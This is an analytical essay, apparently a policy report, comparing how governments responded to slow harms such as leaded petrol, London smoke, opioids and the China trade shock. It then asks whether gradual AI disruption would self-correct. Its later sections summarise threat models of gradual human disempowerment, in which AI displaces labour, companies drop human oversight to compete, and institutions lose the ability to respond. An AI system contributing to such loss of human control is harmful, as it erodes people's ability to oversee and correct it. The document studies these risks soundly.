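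The slow harms in the table belong with the social programmes, and many of the measures were much smaller than a whole education or health budget. When Congress cut Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1981 and the approval rate collapsed, probably few voters outside the affected towns noticed. Slow harms also compete with threats from abroad. When Americans wanted more defence spending, they wanted less social spending, but wanting more social spending did not reduce their support for defence.

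Wlezien also found that people reacted to the money Congress voted but did not separately react to the money agencies spent. If laws work the same way, a weak law relieves almost as much public pressure as a strong one, at least for a while. That would help explain why so many responses in the table failed. The opioid label of 2001 and Britain's early smoke acts let officials point to something they had done. The lawsuits over opioids suggest that the pressure eventually returns.

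The thermostat model has two other weak points. First, if people don't see a harm growing, $P^*$ doesn't change and $R$ is zero however bad the harm gets, which fairly describes leaded petrol between 1926 and the 1960s. Second, public demand has no effect unless somebody acts on it. The American bill to protect children online passed the Senate easily but died in the House, so a lack of demand can hardly have been the problem.

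In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues apply the thermostatic model only to issues that divide the parties. They propose a second model for nonpartisan issues and a third for cultural shifts, where opinion moves in one direction over the long term. Many slow harms start out as nonpartisan issues, which is another reason to doubt that the public will correct them on its own.

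### Long stillness and sudden jumps

The American political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner think that government ignores most problems most of the time and then overreacts to a few. As Boin and colleagues summarise the theory, established agencies and committees keep attention away from people who want change. Those people can describe the problem in a new way or take it to a different body. If enough attention builds up, the old policy changes suddenly.

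Their main evidence comes from budgets. Most yearly changes in a programme's budget are tiny, a few are enormous, and there are fewer middling ones than a bell curve would produce. Jones, Zalányi and Érdi (2014), in *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests*, extended this to US government spending from 1791 to 2010. Suppose officials set each budget by adding a fixed percentage $g$ to the last one. Then

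$$B_t=(1+g)B_{t-1}\quad\Rightarrow\quad B_t=B_0(1+g)^t$$

which is exponential growth. They found three long periods in which spending grew in just this way, separated by breaks at wars or economic collapses.

The formula shows why routine budgeting copes badly with a harm that speeds up. A programme that grows by 3% a year takes 47 years to quadruple, but China's share of the manufactured goods Americans bought quadrupled in the seven years from 2000 to 2007. Aid for displaced workers could not have kept up without a sudden large increase in funding.

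Some researchers make the stronger claim that budget changes follow a power law, in which the chance of a change larger than $x$ falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. They usually check this by plotting the data on logarithmic scales and looking for a straight line. *How to Assess Power Law Behavior Using Stochastic Process Methods* (Fatke, Breunig and Jones, 2020) warns that political scientists have often tested the claim too loosely. The warning deserves some weight because Jones helped to write it. It doesn't affect the basic observation, since budgets can jump without following any exact law.

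Leaded petrol fits this account best. For decades the Public Health Service was responsible for the issue and relied on research from an industry doctor. The Environmental Protection Agency then took over and acted within three years of its creation in 1970. Peters and Hogwood found no organisational changes in environmental policy before the 1960s, 11 in that decade and 22 from 1970 to 1982. Policy on London's smoke also changed little for a long time and then changed suddenly.

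The theory explains timing less well. Of the nine first measures, only the American one of 2009 followed an economic collapse, and none followed a war closely. However, Jones and colleagues were explaining total spending, which a single law on chimneys hardly affects. The Ruhr had almost no period of stability.

### Warnings treated as incidents

Boin and colleagues define a creeping crisis as a threat to shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time, gives early signs, receives varying attention and is not adequately addressed by the authorities. The last condition excludes slow threats that governments handle well, such as ozone loss, so a collection of creeping crises will consist almost entirely of failures.

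*Understanding the Creeping Crisis* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2021) brings together eight case studies, from antibiotic resistance to cyberattacks, and reports that experts understood the threat in every one. But they hedged their predictions, as scientists should, and cautious predictions rarely move politicians. Many people also depended on whatever caused the threat.

Their most useful idea is that officials often deal competently with a small early accident, and everyone then feels the matter is closed although the cause remains. Something like this happened with leaded petrol and OxyContin. After the deaths of 1924, the factories became safer but the fuel stayed the same. OxyContin's new label warned about crushed tablets but did not address long-term prescribing. This idea explains the two cases better than boredom does.

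In one of the eight cases, the earthquakes caused by gas extraction in Groningen, in the north of the Netherlands, the authorities did eventually act. Gas revenue filled the Dutch treasury, and companies and politicians worked together to keep public attention off the tremors. Residents lost trust in the state, which finally ended production almost fifty years before the gas would have run out. Parliament had papers on the earthquakes in its 1988–89 session and a bill to minimise extraction in 2017–18. The lag of nearly thirty years between them would be the third longest in the table.

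### Six conditions compared

Governments might respond faster to a harm when there is a sudden episode, people agree on the cause, there are few producers, a substitute is ready, victims are organised or data are available early. The table shows which of these conditions were present when governments took the first binding measure. For lost jobs, a substitute means other work at similar pay, and the producers are whoever caused the losses. Several entries are judgement calls.

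| Harm | Sudden episode | Agreed cause | Few producers | Ready substitute | Organised victims | Early data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US steel towns | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| British coalfields | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The Ruhr | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China trade shock | No | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Opioids | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
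| Social media | No | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Coal smoke in London | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Leaded petrol in the US | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

*A ready substitute* is the only condition that matches the outcomes. The three corrected harms and the Ruhr had one, and none of the other five fully did. This is what Boin and colleagues mean when they quote the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's remark, "no solution, no problem". But a substitute is not enough, since refiners could have used ethanol instead of lead from the start. Carmakers needed unleaded fuel for their own reasons in the 1970s, DuPont expected to sell the replacements for CFCs, and the Ruhr's steelworks wanted to hire the miners. A substitute seems to help when a powerful company wants it adopted, though this rests on three cases.

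The match could also be luck. Four "yes" marks placed at random over nine cases would land on exactly the four best outcomes once in 126 tries. With six conditions to choose from, a match would turn up about one time in 20. Whoever fills in such a table also knows how each case ended, which makes a match even more likely.

*A sudden episode* gets attention, and Cabane and Kuipers (2025) argue that sudden crises can open the way to reform by exposing weaknesses. Zaman, Rubin and Staupe-Delgado (2024) note in *The challenges experts face during creeping crises* that slow threats tend to be scattered across places and years, so experts have no single event to point to. The table gives moderate support to the idea that episodes speed up responses. Episodes came before the smoke law and the ozone treaty, but also before the weak American law on lay-offs. An episode seems to matter more when its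 victims are the people exposed to the slow harm. The smog killed ordinary Londoners, while the lead deaths of 1924 were among factory workers rather than the wider public.

Having few producers can speed up a response or slow it down. It made the ozone treaty easier to reach, but it also let one company pay for much of the research on lead for forty years, and another shape how doctors thought about painkillers.

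The condition with the least support is *organised victims*, and the argument for it rests on the Ruhr. Miners and steelworkers in Britain and the United States had strong unions and still lost, and the people harmed by lead and CFCs had no organisation.

*Agreement on the cause* was neither necessary nor sufficient for a quick response. London was slow to act on its smoke even though nobody doubted where it came from, while Australia legislated on social media when the science was still in dispute.

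*Early data* helped most clearly with ozone. In the British coalfields, the official unemployment count probably slowed the response by hiding the harm. The best data on lead came after the first limits.

None of the six conditions explains how long societies took to respond. The Ruhr had nearly all of them and responded at once, but London also had most of them when it responded in 1956, 83 years after onset.

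### Did people stop minding?

In two of the nine cases, many people got used to the harm for a long time. Londoners treated fog as part of city life, and Americans drove on leaded petrol for decades without much complaint, though a company was working to reassure them. In five cases (the steel towns, the coalfields, the trade shock, opioids and social media), people minded, but either someone blocked the response or governments responded badly. The Ruhr and the ozone layer largely avoided both problems.

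By this count, habituation is the less common reason for a poor response, but it goes with the longest delays, 49 and 83 years, compared with at most 13 for the other seven harms. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because smoke and lead are also the oldest harms in the table and began before governments had environmental agencies or blood surveys. People may also get used to some of the other seven later, most obviously social media.

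Any count of harms that societies got used to is probably too low, because a harm that a whole society had accepted would produce no lawsuits or inquiries and few histories. Smoke and lead are known as cases of habituation only because people eventually stopped tolerating them.

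## Will gradual AI disruption correct itself?

Societies responded late or weakly to most of the older harms, but many people expect disruption from AI to go better if it comes gradually, because they think societies could notice each problem and fix it before the next one. Others think AI would do its worst damage through gradual change.

### Why gradual change might be manageable

AI developers have made the optimistic argument for years. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental work, would give people and institutions time to understand it, adapt the economy and pass regulation. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, the company described AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It considered this steady improvement good for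 safety because the developer and the public can learn from each release before the next.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* that this argument does not support developing AI at full speed, because people get little time to adjust to each model when many are released close together. OpenAI also contrasted its newer approach with its caution over GPT-2, a language model it initially held back in 2019. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's former policy lead Miles Brundage replied that the company had released GPT-2 in stages and shared the lessons, so the cautious release was also gradual.

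OpenAI now seems to want more than gradual release. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the proposal requires safeguards before each increase in capability.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect slow change, but for a reason that does not depend on developers' restraint. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and getting people and organisations to adopt the products, each of which takes time. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics, because factory owners first had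 to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, leaving time for people to move into new tasks, many of which would involve supervising AI. They still list massive job losses in some occupations and more concentrated power among the likely harms.

In June 2026, the Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, compared the workers AI might affect with those the China trade shock hit in *AI versus the China Shock*. It counted workers as highly exposed to China if imports had grown by at least 15% of their industry's output between 1991 and 2007, and as highly exposed to AI if AI could at least halve the time needed for at least half of their occupation's tasks.

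| | China trade shock | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of workers highly exposed | 5% | Up to 27% |
| Highly exposed workers in the top third of earners | About a third | 43% |
| Highly exposed workers with an advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
| Exposure of the ten most exposed commuting zones, compared with the average zone | 5.8 times | 1.2 times |

These differences matter because the trade shock hurt low-paid workers most. Over 16 years, low-paid workers in exposed industries lost earnings worth about 1.2 years of their initial pay, while the best-paid third lost almost nothing. Local economies also cope better with job losses that are spread thinly across the country. The Economic Innovation Group concludes that AI mainly threatens the kinds of people and places that came through the trade shock fairly well.

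People may also fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, argues that scenarios of gradual decline under AI include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance, which has often accompanied disruptive technology. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already bargained and gone on strike over AI. Jedlička thinks highly skilled workers may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers, and that people may act before an expected harm arrives.

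### Why it might not be

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks that job losses from AI could be too gradual to make news. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, he describes a future in which consulting and software firms hire slightly fewer people each year and new companies need slightly smaller staffs. In this future, no village empties, and by the time enough people have lost out to form a political force, the damage that a law could have prevented has already happened.

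Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, is more worried about harms that combine. She argues that many smaller disruptions could weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock causes a collapse from which society cannot recover. Her scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, includes manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic instability and the loss of rights. Society would then resemble the shallow lake that absorbs fertiliser for years before turning murky. Complaints about each disruption could be modest, and officials could answer each one reasonably well, while nobody measured how much resilience was left.

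*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need people's labour. Workers have received around 60% of American national income for over a century. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives them a reason to educate citizens and keep them reasonably content. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have much less reason to care what citizens wanted.

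Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed the disruption, they would find it hard to stop. Companies would spend some of their growing profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which would make protective laws harder to pass. Companies that kept people in charge of decisions would also lose business to those that did not. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems seek power or that their abilities jump suddenly. It is the bleakest of the three arguments and the most speculative, since it describes economies that have never existed.

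### Growth against the response lag

Suppose a harm grows by a fraction $g$ every year and the response comes after a lag of $L$ years. When the response arrives, the harm is

$$M=(1+g)^L$$

times as large as it was at onset. The table shows $M$ for two growth rates and three lags. Eleven years is the median lag in the older cases. Five years is optimistic but possible, since the first good study of AI and young people's jobs came within three years of onset, and in several cases governments acted within two years of recognition.

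| Yearly growth | 5-year lag | 11-year lag | 15-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 20% | 2.5 times | 7.4 times | 15.4 times |

A government that waits fifteen years to act faces a harm only about twice as large if the harm grows 5% a year, but fifteen times as large if it grows 20% a year. The older cases include both slow and fast growth. American overdose deaths rose by about 8% a year between 1999 and 2018, while China's share of the manufactured goods Americans bought rose by about 22% a year between 2000 and 2007. Nearly all of the increase in China's share took place during a lag of eight years, which was shorter than the median.

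The rapid improvement in AI's capabilities is not enough reason to put it in the bottom row, or below it, because harm does not necessarily grow as fast as capability. On their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a long chain of causes between the two, since AI affects society only once people use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then, but there is still a gap between trying a tool and reorganising a job around it. In hospitals, a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases after doing well in the developer's own tests. A better model would not automatically have fixed this, because the developer had trained the tool on information that doctors would not have had in time.

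The best data on AI and work show no exponential growth so far. The employment gap between young Americans in exposed and less exposed occupations reached 15% by June 2025, having grown by an average of almost six percentage points a year since November 2022. Over the following year it widened by four points, to 19%. If it kept widening by four points a year, it would be nearly 50% by late 2033, eleven years after it began. That would be very bad for young workers, but societies could catch up with linear growth much more easily than with a harm that doubles every four years.

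Gradual change can become abrupt, however. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues show how an abrupt change could happen with a simple model inspired by economists' simulations. In the model, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, because the remaining tasks become more valuable, then collapse shortly before AI can do everything. Workers in such an economy would see their wages rise for years before the harm began, so a long record of slow change would not protect them.

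The argument from slow adoption also applies to some harms better than others. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an attacker can do damage without waiting for an organisation to change how it works. Slow adoption is therefore a decent reason to expect gradual job losses, but no reason to expect cyberattacks to increase gradually.

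Under the formula, the two ways to limit the damage are to slow the harm and to shorten the lag. Developers could slow the harm by releasing models gradually, provided they leave time between releases. Governments mostly control the lag.

### Can anyone tell that AI did it?

Narayanan and Kapoor compare two industries that already use AI. When a self-driving car crashes, people blame the company at once. Regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, a self-driving car company with a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, and Cruise fell behind. Social media companies compete using AI to choose the posts people see, but nobody can easily show that a particular feed made a particular child ill. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is one reason regulators were slow to act, and they expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

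A shortage of entry-level jobs is clearly the same kind of harm as social media's, since neither applicants nor economists can be sure of the cause. Leicht expects AI's role in disasters to be hard to establish too. A cyberattack carried out with AI's help would look much like any other, so officials would probably tighten the rules on computer security. By the time investigators had worked out what AI contributed, politicians would have moved on to other issues.

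Jedlička replies that the true cause of a lay-off matters less politically than whom the public blames for it. The older cases mostly support him. Australia, for example, legislated on social media while the science was in dispute, so uncertainty about the cause need not delay a law.

Societies can respond to a harm without knowing its cause, but to correct it they have to get the cause roughly right. Otherwise they can easily pass the wrong law. If voters blame AI for a hiring slump that high interest rates caused, a tax on AI will not bring the jobs back. Cheaper borrowing may not bring them back either if voters blame interest rates for jobs that AI has taken over.

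### Do the people who lose have political weight?

The people AI is most likely to affect look politically stronger than North Carolina's furniture workers. They earn more, are more likely to have degrees, and could be far more numerous. Downs thought slow problems fade from politics partly because they usually hurt less than 15% of the population. AI could affect more than a quarter of workers on the Economic Innovation Group's broadest definition. Companies are already nervous about the political response. In Axios' *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, warned that bad politics could crush AI companies if they did not find ways to share the wealth they create.

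But the comparison with the trade shock is about people who already have jobs, and the measurable losses so far are among people who have not been hired. Young graduates have the education that protected workers in the 2000s but lack the experience. The Economic Innovation Group itself notes that the trade shock most hurt workers who had been with their employers only a short time or had a weak attachment to work. A 23-year-old looking for a first job has no employer to bargain with and usually no union, whereas the screenwriters who struck over AI had a contract to renegotiate.

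Because exposed jobs are spread so evenly, each town's losses should be smaller, but politicians will also feel less local pressure. The Ruhr got help at once partly because its miners were concentrated in one region and one industry. But American steelworkers and British miners were just as concentrated and still lost, so being spread out may weaken young graduates' influence less than it seems.

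An even spread does not guarantee small local losses, either. Suppose the ratios in the table apply to the share of workers who are highly exposed. In the places that trade hit hardest, about 29% of workers would have been highly exposed (5.8 times 5%). In the places most exposed to AI, the share could be 32% (1.2 times 27%), and the average place would be nearly as exposed. Exposure is not the same as job loss, and the 27% includes many people whose jobs AI may improve. But if AI destroyed exposed jobs at the rate Chinese imports did, workers would have few places left to move to.

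The Economic Innovation Group argues that a shock this large is unlikely because replacing millions of workers would take far more computing hardware than exists, and data centres take time to build. It adds that a nationwide slump would be easier to fight with interest rates than one confined to a few furniture towns, and that AI on that scale should bring rapid economic growth. These are sensible points about total employment, but they are less reassuring for someone whose occupation has disappeared, since lower interest rates do not make an old skill valuable again.

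### When the harm weakens the response

Most slow harms leave government able to respond. Leaded petrol did not make it harder for Congress to pass a law, and British miners who lost their strike could still vote. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would cause harm and also weaken government's ability to respond.

A strike works only if the employer needs the workers, so steel and furniture workers lost much of their influence along with their jobs. AI could do the same in many industries at once, and to officials and soldiers as well as factory workers.

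Kulveit and colleagues also describe a version in which nobody gets poorer. The economy grows quickly, people live well on government payments or shares, and AI systems make a growing proportion of the decisions. This would be the purest form of habituation, because people would have little reason to complain while they were losing the means to object later. The older cases were different, since in all of them somebody was ill, dead or out of work.

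Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will keep people in control because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. Kulveit and colleagues think companies will have to cut the expense of supervision to survive. Cruise's failure supports the first view, but regulators had made carelessness expensive by threatening licences. On social media, where mistakes were harder to attribute to anyone, competition pushed companies to rely more on AI in their feeds. The outcome probably differs by industry, depending on whether regulators can see the mistakes.

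Jedlička finds it implausible that people would smoothly lose their power, because they would revolt before the process was complete. That is a fair criticism of any scenario in which nobody resists, but resistance often fails, as it did when the Luddites tried to stop the looms. Jedlička accepts that suppressed revolts can strengthen those in power, and warns that humanity's past escapes from dangerous technology may reflect survivorship bias.

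Many countries already publish workers' share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from work. If both fell for years while the economy grew, governments would be losing part of their reason to listen to citizens. A fall would not prove Kulveit and colleagues right, because owners of land or stock can gain at workers' expense without AI. But it would be a reason to act before the political effects were obvious.

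### Waiting for a warning shot

Some people who expect politicians to neglect AI put their hopes in a warning shot, a sudden, limited harm that alerts people to a larger one in time to act. The older cases include at least seven sudden episodes that might have served as warning shots.

| Episode | What followed |
|---|---|
| London fogs of 1873, 1880 and 1892 | No law on home fires |
| Deaths of American lead workers, 1924 | Safer factories, but leaded petrol back on sale in 1926 |
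| Youngstown steelworks closure, 1977 | Two months' notice of lay-offs, after 11 years |
| London smog, 1952 | Clean Air Act after four years |
| Report of the ozone hole, 1985 | Montreal Protocol after two years |

Only the last two helped bring about a correction, and in both cases substitutes for the harmful product were available or nearly available. Two in seven probably overstates how often warnings help, since historians are less likely to remember warnings that led to nothing.

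Leicht gives several reasons why AI might do worse. Near misses rarely make headlines, so a system that almost causes a disaster prompts little change. Safeguards may prevent minor misuse while letting through a few determined attackers, in which case the first serious event could be very large. And a shock may draw attention to the wrong problem. If a convincing fake video crashed the stock market, for example, politicians would probably regulate fake videos.

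He also suspects that only the first big shock matters, because by the next one politicians have taken sides and drafted their laws. London is a counterexample, since three deadly fogs passed without a law on home fires and a fourth led to one. But the last two fogs were sixty years apart, and few supporters of AI regulation would want to wait that long for a second chance.

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal was close to an ideal warning shot, since it did little damage and the government soon began preparing stricter rules. Those rules may well make AI agents safer, but they will not help a graduate who cannot find work or a pupil who has stopped learning to write. Warning shots tend to prompt a response to the particular harm they expose, and harms that consist of something not happening, such as a job never being advertised, may never produce a warning shot.

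### Measures prepared in advance

Governments could do some of the work of correction before the harm is large. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience, and their examples include early warning systems, compulsory reports of AI failures, protection for whistleblowers and support for fair labour markets. Most of these would be useful whether AI progress is fast or slow. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* similarly argues that if AI could transform the economy within ten years, and nobody knows what benefits and dangers it will bring, governments should build the capacity to deal with many possible outcomes.

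Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restrictions on what companies may release, partly because rivals can match a leading model within months. But in their 2026 essay they concede that American governments have done little to build resilience. They saw no concrete federal action even on audits and transparency, which people on both sides of the debate support. They blame vetoes and procedures that have accumulated over years, and fear that presidents will use emergency powers if normal policymaking keeps failing. This is a problem for anyone who relies on society to adapt, because the institutions that would have to adapt are already struggling.

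Preparation can also fail if somebody has to decide to use it, as when President Bush declined to use the tariff law against Chinese goods. The triplicate prescription forms held back OxyContin without any such decision. Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers that stop trading automatically, which regulators introduced after automated trading apparently contributed to a brief crash in 2010.

A government could do the same for first jobs. Suppose it had passed a law in 2022 that paid employers to hire young people in any group of occupations where their employment had stayed at least 10% behind the rest for a year. If the American gap widened steadily at first, it passed 10% in the summer of 2024, and the payments would have begun in the summer of 2025, less than three years after the gap began. Nobody would have had to determine whether AI, remote work or interest rates had caused it.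 However, somebody would have had to measure the gap from the start, and researchers first published such a measure in August 2025.

An automatic rule will sometimes act when it should not. If a recession triggered the hiring subsidy, the government would spend money on young people who needed work anyway, and that mistake is tolerable. An automatic ban on a useful product could do more harm, so automatic rules suit payments and reporting duties better than bans. They can also be repealed, as the triplicate form requirement was.
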